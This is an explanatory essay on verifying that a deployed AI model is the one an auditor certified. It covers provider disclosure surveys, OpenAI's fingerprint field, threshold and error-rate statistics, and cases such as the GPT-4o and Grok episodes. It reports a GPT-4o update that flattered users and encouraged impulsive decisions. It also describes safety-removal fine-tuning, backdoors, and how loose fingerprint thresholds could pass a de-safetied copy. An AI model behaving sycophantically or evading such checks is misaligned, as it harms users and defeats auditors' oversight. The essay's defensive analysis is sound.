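# Structural identity verification as evidence for certifying deployed AI systems

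## What is structural identity verification, and why would a certificate need it?

Structural identity verification means checking which AI model is running by examining the model's internal numbers or measuring its internal computation, rather than relying on the name a company gives it. Its main proposed use is in auditing and certification. An auditor examines one model at one time, but the people who later rely on the findings usually reach a model over the internet, on computers they cannot inspect. They need some reason to think it is the model the auditor examined.

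Suppose that an auditor tests a language model in March, finds that it reliably refuses to help with building weapons, and issues a certificate with the model's name on it. In June a user sends a question to an endpoint, the internet address at which a company's computers accept requests, and the endpoint carries the same name. Ordinarily, the June answer is connected to the March tests by that name and the company's assurance that nothing relevant has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) discusses a common case in which the connection is even weaker, because the auditor works with special access before the public service opens. A public model name directs a request to whatever combination of model, instructions and filters the company has in place at that moment. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found no company in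 its sample whose published information would let an outsider confirm that the running system matches the one tested.

The provider is the company that runs the model and answers requests. It may not be the developer that trained the model, since many firms host open-weight models, which anyone can download. The auditor runs the tests that support the certificate. The verifier is anyone who later wants to know whether the certificate still applies, such as a regulator, a hospital that buys the service, or the original auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent review of leading AI companies, distinguishes evaluation, which measures a system's properties, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. The March tests are evaluation. Checking in June whether the same model is running is verification, and it requires enrolment, which means recording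 something about the reference model (the exact model tested) when the certificate is issued.

### Weights, activations and hashes

Current language models are neural networks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes such a network as a graph whose nodes are simple computing units, or neurons, and whose edges carry weights. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron influences another. Training automatically adjusts billions of weights until the network predicts text well. The final weights are stored in a file, and they distinguish one model from another of the same design.

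To answer a question, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the network's layers in order. In the simplest kind of layer, the software multiplies the incoming list h by a table of weights W, adds further learned numbers b and applies a fixed function φ, so that the next list is h′ = φ(Wh + b). A language model's layers have more parts but work on the same principle. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate lists are called activations, or hidden states. Activations depend on the weights as well as the input, so measuring them can reveal information about the weights without direct access to the weights.

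The last layer produces logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. With only two candidates, scores of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 73% and 27%. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. Because the choice usually involves chance, an unchanged model can answer the same question in different ways, so a surprising answer shows little by itself about whether the provider has swapped the model.

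Some verifiers can see much more of this than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "black-box" for access to outputs alone, "grey-box" for access that adds partial views such as the logits, and "white-box" for access that extends to the weights and all internal components.

Two routine operations, fine-tuning and quantisation, change the weights of a finished model. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a way to adapt a model to a specific task or make it more useful in general. Whoever controls the fine-tuning can also use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, or to remove the safety training. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such changes are hard to detect from the finished model alone. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which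 saves memory and money. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, nearly every weight changes slightly.

Whether a quantised model still counts as the certified one depends on how identity is defined. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a study of how to audit hosted models from the text they release, defines identity as a model's family and size, so reducing a model's precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4 leaves its identity intact. That definition is sensible for catching a provider who serves a smaller model in place of a larger one, but it looks too coarse for a safety certificate. Read literally, it would also accept a copy of the same family and size after someone had fine-tuned away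 its refusals. A certificate therefore needs its own rule for which changes leave the model the same for the certificate's purposes.

Computer security has long used cryptographic hash functions to identify exact copies of a file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same value, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a value. Auditors of firmware already cite the hash of the program they examined, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, and the version-control system Git labels each saved state of a project with a hash of its contents. A provider could similarly publish a weight commitment, a short value that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. A digital signature shows who made a statement, because only the holder of a secret key can produce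 the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

### The file, the running model and the deployed system

A matching hash verifies a file, but the user in June interacts with a running model, which software creates by loading the weights into memory and running inputs through them. An operator can hash one file and load another. The serving software can also quantise the weights while loading them, or combine them with a small set of fine-tuned weights, which changes the computation even though the file on disk is genuine.

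Conversely, a network's hash can change while the function it computes stays the same. *Position* (Glukhov, 2026) gives the example of swapping neurons within a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights, which reorders the list of weights and so changes the hash.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system for auditing companies that fine-tune and run models for clients. The system checks the stored records separately from the computation. One check compares hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records. Another repeats a chosen part of the computation inside protected hardware and compares the results with the records. The hash check must pass first, because repeating a computation proves little if its starting data are false.

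The deployed system surrounds the running model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's text), filters that block certain requests or answers, document retrieval, access to tools such as web search, the routing that decides which model receives a request, and the serving software. Ristea and Mavroudis count any of these as part of the configuration if it may materially affect the behaviour the auditor evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall separate changes to the model from changes to the surrounding system, and add another layer for differences between a company's chatbot and the programming interface it sells to developers.

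A provider could switch off a filter that caught questions about weapons without changing any weights. A check on the weights would correctly pass, but the user would face a system that the auditor never tested. The auditor's choice of what to test can also create a mismatch. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several kinds of access, including access to versions of a model with minimal safeguards, which auditors use to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. Those results describe a version that the public may never use, even when its weights are closely related to those of the deployed model. The paper's glossary uses the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole system from one component evaluated in isolation.

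### Two claims in one certificate

Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim such as "this certified model refuses to help with building weapons" into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that some configuration had the property when the auditor tested it, and the referential assertion is that people who use the name now reach that configuration. The substantive assertion depends on the auditor's tests. The referential assertion needs identity evidence, which by itself implies nothing about safety. If the tests were poor, perfect identity evidence only assures a later user that they have the exact model the auditor misjudged. But if nobody can trace the tested model, a user can't tell whether even a well-supported finding applies to the model they are using. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" when the identifier lets a later party recover the exact configuration the claim was about,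 and "unbound" otherwise.

If an identity check fails, the March results no longer automatically apply, and somebody has to test the new model or argue that the change does not matter. The failure does not show that the new model is dangerous, since the provider may have replaced the March model with a safer one.

Repeating the March tests in June can expose a change, but Glukhov argues that it cannot establish that the model is the same. Two models that agree on every tested input may still differ on an untested one, including a trigger chosen by an attacker. Glukhov is just as sceptical of internal structure. Many arrangements of weights yield the same function, as the swapped neurons show, so any claim of identity from structure presupposes a convention about which differences to ignore. For certification, this problem seems less serious than that of untested inputs. The auditor tested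 one particular set of weights, which a hash fixes completely, and a convention is needed only if the certificate has to survive changes such as quantisation. Untested inputs are harder to deal with because some will remain after any finite number of tests.

Certificates need structural identity verification because they are meant to last. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that stay valid only while their underlying assumptions hold, with an automatic downgrade or a review after any material change. This works only if somebody notices the change. Otherwise, Ristea and Mavroudis observe, auditors and regulators must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly one with an uncertified system. Both options are burdensome. Glukhov also cites an annex of the European Union's AI Act that refers to "identification and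 traceability of the AI system", and urges regulators to specify what that identification is based on.

### Where the proposal comes from

Anthony Coslett proposes structural identity verification in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (2026), the thirteenth paper in a series on how to verify which model is running. The paper starts from publicly available tools that remove safety training from open-weight models on ordinary hardware. People use these tools to get a model that feels familiar but no longer refuses. Coslett argues that the modified copy is no longer the model it is presented as, and reports that the modification left measurable traces in the copies tested.

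Companies' existing controls can miss a change of model. Coslett names three that may all remain valid afterwards: artifact identity, which concerns the file; workload identity, which concerns the software process and its credentials; and agent authorisation, an AI agent's permission to act on someone's behalf. Coslett's companion note, *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, makes the general point that deployment software authenticates files, credentials and agents but does not verify which network is computing. For example, an agent with valid access to a company's email keeps that access when somebody replaces the model behind it.

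A verifier who has the hash of the certified weights and can see which weights the provider has loaded will catch the modification by comparing hashes, without measuring activations. The modification can go undetected if a registry has accepted the modified file as genuine, if nobody checks what the provider loaded, or if the verifier sees only credentials. Coslett has patent applications pending and so has a commercial interest in the method.

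The paper calls structural identity verification a "candidate evidentiary layer" for assessments of running AI systems, including those emerging under the AI Act. An evidentiary layer is one of several kinds of evidence in the case for trusting a system. Test results provide evidence about how a model behaves, logs about what a system did, credentials about who may operate it, and structural evidence about which model did the computing. The paper calls the layer a "candidate" because it presents the method as something for auditors and regulators to assess, not as an accepted standard.

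Coslett's method works on activations, and other researchers have taken several approaches to the same question. Checks on weight files compare the stored or loaded weights with the record from enrolment, by hash or by a looser measure of similarity. Activation fingerprints are compact measurements of how a model's hidden states respond to chosen inputs, and a verifier accepts them if they fall within a threshold of the enrolled measurements. In recomputation, the verifier runs the claimed model on the same input and compares the tokens or activations with those the provider returned, as in the two variants of *DiFR* (2025). A cryptographic proof of inference lets a provider prove mathematically that a response came from committed weights, and a zero-knowledge proof does so without revealing anything else. Trusted hardware isolates a computation from the machine's operator and issues an attestation,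 a signed statement of what software and data were present at loading. Tests on outputs infer the model's identity from the text or token probabilities it returns. They are behavioural, not structural, but they need no cooperation from the provider and are often all that an outsider can run.

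## Can outsiders tell today whether the served system is the evaluated one?

For the main commercial services, outsiders generally cannot tell whether the served system is the evaluated one. They can read the provider's safety report, look up the model in the documentation and see which model name is returned with each answer, but they have to trust the provider that this information is accurate. In two 2026 studies, Abraham and Bucknall surveyed what companies disclose, and Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the most detailed label they could find on any provider's answers.

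### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their 29 questions cover version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and whether outsiders may run tests. They used four other questions to assess the public documentation of seven hosting companies, such as Replicate and Together AI, which serve models from many developers.

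They then tried to connect each company's latest safety evaluation to a model that users could reach through its API, the interface through which other software sends requests. They called this connection a chain of custody and counted it as complete only if the evaluation named a unique version and described the tests well enough for somebody else to repeat them, and if users could still request that version. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

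A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot.

| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias means | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot users can request | 1 (in part) |
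| A way to trace an API response back to an evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy for a specific model version | 0 |

Six of the nine companies publish safety comparisons between successive versions, and Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long, so the zeros do not reflect a lack of testing.

Abraham and Bucknall use OpenAI's GPT-5 to show what is missing. OpenAI published a safety report, or system card, with scores for several variants in different categories of unsafe content, and it calls these variants gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers using the API, however, can request a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot earned the scores. An auditor might reasonably guess that it was the earliest one, but could not confirm this from any public document. OpenAI's usage policies also cover the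 service as a whole, so the auditor can't tell which revision of the rules applied to the tested version.

Anthropic came closest to a complete chain linking the evaluated system to the served one. Since the 4.6 generation of its Claude models, it has documented identifiers that each refer to one fixed snapshot, and it reports that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7. Abraham and Bucknall gave it credit for this but describe the result as partial. For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so those scores may not describe the model on sale. More fundamentally, the provider's server fills in the model name in an API response, and no public mechanism lets a user check that name against the weights, system prompt and filters in use.

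OpenAI could fix the naming problem in the GPT-5 card by adding a line of text. Outsiders would still need some form of identity evidence to tell whether the label was correct, since a wrong label would look the same.

### One name, several systems

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. These are not silent updates as Abraham and Bucknall define them, because DeepSeek disclosed them in its release notes. Even so, a safety finding about "deepseek-chat" is hard to use unless the evaluator recorded the date. Even with the date, the reader has to trust that DeepSeek's notes are complete.

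Other companies handle aliases similarly. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that its aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended using specific versions in production. This advice is sensible, but it only helps users who know they are using an alias.

The name is also less informative when several companies serve the same model. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose what precision it uses. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, 143 days later. Buyers may therefore still be using a model through another company after its developer has withdrawn it.

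Replicate is the best evidence that companies could do better. It identifies each version of a hosted model by a hash of its contents, and users can still request older versions by hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash with the test results, and a later user can request exactly that version. Abraham and Bucknall take this to show that a commercial service can already tie a name to fixed contents, and that most providers don't offer a way to do so. They go further and write that an evaluator can verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one.

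That last step seems too strong if the host might cheat or make a mistake. The user sees a hash in Replicate's interface, not the memory of the machine that produces the answer. The hash rules out an ordinary update under an old name, the most common problem in this survey, but not a host that loads something else. Replicate also hosts models whose owners have agreed to put them there. A company that keeps its weights secret could still publish their hash, but outsiders would have no file to check it against.

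Terms of service can bar outsiders from running their own tests. Six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking outright or restrict competing uses in language that could cover it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score in the survey, has one of the most explicit bans. Abraham and Bucknall mention that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and that press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. They propose legal protection for good-faith testers and a set of triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation.

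One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score, but nobody independently rescored the companies, so the study has no measure of how far two raters would agree. It also contains at least one slip, since the number of companies whose change logs describe changes in behaviour is four in the text but three in the score beside it. Access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, which may have affected its low score. The ranking of companies therefore deserves less weight than the zeros. The authors searched for counterexamples to every zero, and a single public document would have overturned any of them.

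The survey also covers only public materials at one point in time. A company may keep excellent internal records of which weights it tested and where it deployed them. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Some of OpenAI's API responses include an identifier more specific than the model name, a short code called system_fingerprint that developers can record and compare. Despite its name, the code is a label that OpenAI supplies, not a measurement of the model. OpenAI describes it as representing the "backend configuration that the model runs with", in text reproduced in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for openai.types.chat.chat_completion*.

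Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this label stays constant. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values from six OpenAI model names (two aliases and four dated snapshots). Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests to one name. They sent all requests from one account in the United States, with the same prompt and random seed. They also set the temperature to zero, which makes word choice much less random. Because they held the user's side constant, any variation in the label had to come from OpenAI's side.

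| Model name | Share of responses with the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Suppose an auditor had recorded the most common value for the most stable of these, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and had treated any other value as a sign of substitution. The auditor would have flagged about 81% of responses, so the field is useless for telling whether a certificate still applies.

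This doesn't mean that OpenAI was running 223 versions of gpt-4.1. A large provider spreads requests over many machines, which can differ in hardware and serving software while running identical weights. Any such difference might produce a new code. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what goes into the field, so an outsider who sees a new code can't tell a change of weights from a routine software upgrade. An unchanged code wouldn't prove that the weights are the same either, because the provider decides what the field contains.

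The codes carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the alias as pointing to the August snapshot at the time. The gpt-4.1 alias similarly overlapped with its own dated snapshot. The codes could therefore help a developer notice which snapshot an alias points to, but they vary far too much to identify one fixed configuration.

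Ristea and Mavroudis conclude more broadly that none of the six names resolves stably enough to support a safety claim. By their own definition, stability fails when a name leads to materially different configurations. They counted labels without comparing answers, so their data cannot show whether any of the differences affected behaviour. They do establish the narrower but useful point that a user cannot rely on this field to find out whether behaviour was affected. The study also covers only one company, one account and a handful of older models. Its findings are probably becoming less important in practice, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

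### GPT-4o in April 2025

Users who know only a model's name can be served different versions of it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company began to release on Thursday 24 April and finished releasing the next day. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

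Within a week, a person using "GPT-4o" could have talked to the old model, the updated one, the updated one with a new system prompt, and the old one again. During the release and the reversal, two people may have had different models at the same moment. A check on the weights could have detected the update and its reversal, but not the new system prompt on Sunday night, which didn't change the weights.

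OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch a year earlier, so another was not unusual. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the reversal, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. This is right for those who had tested ChatGPT itself, but less clear for those who had used a dated snapshot through the API, because OpenAI's account concerns an update to ChatGPT. The API users' findings may still have held, but they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the snapshot was unchanged.

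Identity evidence would not have prevented the episode, because OpenAI's own tests missed the fault. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it went ahead although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. With a reliable identifier, an outside researcher who noticed the strange answers could at least have confirmed that the model was new and reported the fault against a particular version. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, which should make surprises rarer, but users still cannot check the announcements.

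### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In late December 2025, users of the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Regulators in several countries responded within weeks. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it is still unclear which version of the model produced the images and which replaced it.

Public documents from two regulators investigating X mention Grok without naming a version. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, refers only to "a Grok model on X" in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an inquiry into "Grok's functionalities" under the EU's law on online platforms.

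Outsiders could see that Grok's image output on X had changed. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that about half of 20,000 images sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share on X had fallen below 10%. The group inferred that X had added some safeguards, but found that Grok's own website and app still produced much more explicit material.

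X announced restrictions on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the company cited unspecified "technological measures" against editing pictures of real people and said it would block certain images in countries where they were illegal. From then on, what Grok would do depended on the country and on whether the user went through X or the website. None of these restrictions necessarily required new weights. xAI might have retrained the model, put a filter in front of it or done both, and the published measurements fit all three possibilities.

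Regulators still had ways to investigate despite the missing version number. Ofcom has used its legal powers to demand extensive information from X and may well know which models were running. Its case also concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its service, which does not depend entirely on identifying a set of weights. The name "Grok" is ambiguous even before versions are considered. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, distinguishes three variants of the service and finds that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok at all.

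The lack of a stable reference matters more for testing whether the remedy worked. An update to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023) describes research by Ofcom staff on Grok on X in February and March 2026. X had already introduced its restrictions by then, so the researchers were probably not observing the system that had caused the complaints. Without X's cooperation, they could not access the December version for comparison. Ofcom's investigation was still open in October 2026, and in early December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's investigation.

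### Later promises and checks

Anthropic has made the clearest promise about its model names. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it guarantees that the underlying model stays constant for as long as an identifier exists. Developers can also query Anthropic's servers to find out which identifier an alias currently stands for, using a function described in *Get a Model*. These help an honest provider's customers avoid an accidental change of model. But the guarantee and the answer both come from Anthropic, and customers cannot test either against the weights.

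*From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey of security for hosted models, suggests that outsiders are still in much the same position. All the methods it reviews for proving how a provider computed an answer require the provider to take part. It also covers a statistical test that customers can run alone, but identifying a model this way requires samples from the reference weights. With a closed model, customers can only compare the API's current answers with ones they collected from it earlier. Someone who saved enough answers at the time of the audit may therefore be able to detect that the service has since changed. A hospital that signs up three months later could do this only if the auditor had saved such answers and was willing to share them.

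## What would identity evidence have to guarantee?

Identity evidence has to let a later user tell whether a certificate applies to the service they are using. Software engineers have largely solved this problem for ordinary programs, and Ristea and Mavroudis draw on their solutions to write definitions that also fit hosted AI models.

### Resolution, stability and bound claims

A resolution r maps identifiers to system configurations. If r(i) = s, the identifier i refers to the configuration s. If r(i) = ⊥, i refers to no configuration, as happens after a company withdraws a model.

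Git has several kinds of identifiers, which differ in whether the contents they refer to can change. A commit hash, which labels a saved state of a project, always refers to the same contents for every user. A branch name such as "main" refers to whatever the developers saved most recently on that branch. A tag such as "release-2.0" refers to one saved state, and developers by convention leave it there, although they can move or delete it. The name of a dated snapshot of a hosted model is most like a tag, because the provider promises not to change the model but nothing in the name enforces this.

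An identifier has referential stability over a context C if every use of it within C leads to the same configuration. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or some combination, and any claim of stability has to specify it. For example, the name "main" might be stable for an afternoon, and a model's name might be stable for customers in one country while the provider tests a new version on everyone else.

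A claim is bound if its identifier refers to something and keeps referring to the same thing throughout the context in which people will use the claim. "Commit 9f3c2e1 contains no passwords" is bound wherever people use Git, but "The main branch contains no passwords" becomes unbound with the next commit, whether or not that commit adds a password. A safety certificate issued in March under a model's public name can likewise become unbound by June without any announcement.

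Ristea and Mavroudis call stability necessary but not sufficient for a substantive claim. It is not sufficient because a commit hash identifies a faulty program as reliably as a sound one. It is necessary for relying on earlier tests, though the claim can be true without it. If an untested model replaces the one tested in March, it might also refuse to help with weapons, but a user in June could no longer cite the March tests as a reason to believe that it does.

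A resolution fails when an identifier leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, but the definitions leave open which differences are material. That depends on the claim. Replacing a cooling fan in the data centre is not material to a claim about refusals, but removing a safety filter is. Changes to numerical precision, serving software and hardware are harder to classify, and providers make them routinely.

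### Nine requirements

Evidence that keeps a certificate bound to a deployed system has to settle what counts as a material change and withstand mistakes and cheating by the people involved. It has to meet nine requirements.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A stated sameness rule | After a change, the auditor and the provider disagree about whether the certificate still applies |
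| Sensitivity to changes that matter | A copy without its safety training passes |
| Known error rates | Nobody can tell how much a pass or a failure is worth |
| Freshness | The provider replays an old measurement, or changes the model after the check |
| A tie to the responses users receive | The verifier reaches the certified model and users reach another |
| A trustworthy enrolled reference | Later checks correctly match the wrong model |
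| Independence from the provider | The provider vouches for itself |
| Confidentiality of the weights | The check leaks the model, or the provider refuses to take part |
| A record that others can re-examine | A verifier's mistake goes unnoticed |

The rule for what counts as the same system has to come first, because it determines what the auditor enrols and which of the verifier's answers are errors.

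### What "the same model" can mean

A claim that two models are the same can rest on their behaviour, their internal structure or their training process, and Glukhov argues that each basis needs its own definition of sameness. A behavioural definition has to state a range of inputs and how closely the outputs must agree. A structural definition needs a "gauge fix", a convention for choosing among the arrangements of weights that compute the same function. The convention might be to sort the neurons in each layer into a standard order. A process definition has to state when two training runs count as producing the same system and which deviations make the result a new one.

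These definitions can disagree about ordinary cases. Glukhov gives the example of a quantised model, which may count as the same within a behavioural tolerance but different by structure. A model retrained from scratch on the same data with a new random seed may count as the same by process, although its weights are quite different. A copy with its refusals fine-tuned away could match the original on every question in an ordinary benchmark, and so meet a behavioural definition whose inputs exclude dangerous requests.

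Other researchers have also asked for clearer definitions. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that much writing about language models assumes an answer to what makes two of them the same. They propose four levels at which one might count models. In *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (2026), Coslett, who proposed structural identity verification, uses measurements to reach a similar position. Patterns in a model's output can pass to a second model trained to imitate the first, and they wear away under further fine-tuning. Coslett reports that measurements of hidden states were stable under the non-destructive training tested, and concludes that any identity claim must specify what kind of measurement it is about.

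That stability could be a drawback in certification. A measurement that hardly changes under further training may be good for identifying which model a copy descends from, but a certificate holder also needs to know whether anyone has retrained the copy since the audit.

A safety certificate starts from the exact weights the auditor tested, but how a provider made a version can also help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe reproducible builds, in which the same source files always produce a bit-for-bit identical program. If a provider's quantisation procedure is reproducible in this sense, the auditor can run it on the certified weights and compute the hash of the low-precision file the provider should be serving.

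### Why the rule must list authorised deployments

A provider might serve a certified model with 16-bit weights most of the time and with 8-bit weights when demand peaks. If the certificate is meant to cover both, the sameness rule has to list both as authorised deployments, each with its own enrolled reference.

Without a list of authorised deployments, a verifier who compares hashes will fail the 8-bit version every time, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off whenever the service is busy. A fingerprint with a threshold loose enough to accept the 8-bit version may also accept a dangerous one. Suppose quantisation moves the fingerprint by 8 units, and fine-tuning away the refusals moves it by only 3. Any threshold that accepts the quantised model will then accept the fine-tuned one too. With a separate reference for each authorised deployment, the verifier can demand a close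 match to one of them.

A general permission for "any 8-bit version" would give the verifier no particular result to compare with, because software can round weights to 8 bits in many ways. The auditor also needs a reason for putting each version on the approved list, since rounding billions of weights can change a model's behaviour. That may mean repeating the safety tests on the 8-bit version, or at least the tests whose results seem most likely to change.

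The list also has to stay current as the service changes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, describes a scheme in which users can request a certificate with each response and compare it with one in a public registry of audited systems. Any change to the system breaks the match. The survey notes that providers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them, in which case users would see a failed match most of the time. A sameness rule can reduce this problem by authorising specific routine changes in advance and providing a quicker review for others. But if it authorises too much, the certificate becomes as uninformative as the model's name.

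Once the rule exists, the check must be able to detect the changes that the rule excludes. A high overall success rate is poor evidence that it can. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that much research on identifying models from their outputs aims to tell one model from another, using methods that average out variation within a single model. These methods may therefore miss an update made under an unchanged name. Developers of a check should report separate detection rates for an unrelated model, a smaller model of the same family, a lightly fine-tuned copy and an unauthorised low-precision version. A single average could hide a complete failure to detect the fine-tuned copies, which are perhaps the most worrying for safety.

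### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose that a regulator checks 1,000 endpoints whose providers all claim to serve certified models, and that 20 of them (2%) actually serve something else. The check detects 95% of substitutions and has a false rejection rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly fails 1% of the genuine endpoints. On average, the results would be:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
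| Substituted | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Genuine | 9.8 | 970.2 | 980 |
| Total | 28.8 | 971.2 | 1,000 |

Of the 28.8 endpoints that fail, 19 are real substitutions, so a failure correctly identifies a substitution about 66% of the time. The check makes few mistakes, but there are so many genuine endpoints that wrongly failing 1% of them adds 9.8 failures, about half the number of detected substitutions. A regulator who withdrew a certificate after every failure would wrong an honest provider about one time in three.

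A pass raises the regulator's confidence that an endpoint is genuine from 98% to 970.2/971.2, or about 99.9%. This reduces the chance of a substitution from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 970.

The same calculation works for any starting rate if the regulator uses odds. A failure multiplies the odds of substitution by 0.95/0.01, or 95, and a pass divides them by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. If 20% of the endpoints were substituted, 96% of failures would be actual substitutions, but about 1 in 80 of the endpoints that passed would still be serving the wrong model. If only 0.1% were substituted, fewer than one in ten failures would be actual substitutions. The 2% in the example is an assumption, and a regulator would rarely know the true figure. A verifier should therefore report the check's error rates and let readers apply their own estimate of how common substitution is.

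Repeating the check on the endpoints that failed would help a great deal if its errors were independent. On average, about 18 substituted endpoints and 0.1 genuine ones would fail twice, so an endpoint that failed twice would almost always be a substituted one. But if a genuine endpoint failed because it runs on unusual hardware, it will probably fail again for the same reason, so a second check that uses a different method is more informative than a repeat of the first.

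When substitution is rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms can make most alarms false. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) works through the example of a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are right, because the test wrongly flags about 19 healthy people for each person with the condition. At that rate, a trial of 13,000 healthy people could easily produce no false positives.

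### What zero errors can show

Developers of a new check may report that it made no errors in testing. The rule of three gives the largest error rate still plausible after such a result. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without an error, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for medical trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect.

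For the medical test above, zero false positives in 13,000 trials is compatible with a false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of positive results would be correct.

Forensic science has faced the same problem. In a 2016 report, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that juries should hear the upper limit on a method's false positive rate, because the main danger is underestimating the rate. In one study it reviewed, 37 fingerprint experts each compared 12 pairs of prints chosen at random from different sources, and they made no errors in the 444 comparisons. PCAST calculated that the true false positive rate could still have been as high as 1 in 148.

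The same experts also compared 12 pairs of prints from different fingers that a database search had ranked as very similar. They made three errors in 444 comparisons, and the upper limit was 1 in 58. Error rates for AI fingerprints may also depend on how similar the tested models are. Models from unrelated developers are easier to tell apart, so an error rate measured on them is weak evidence of how often a test would confuse a certified model with its fine-tuned copy.

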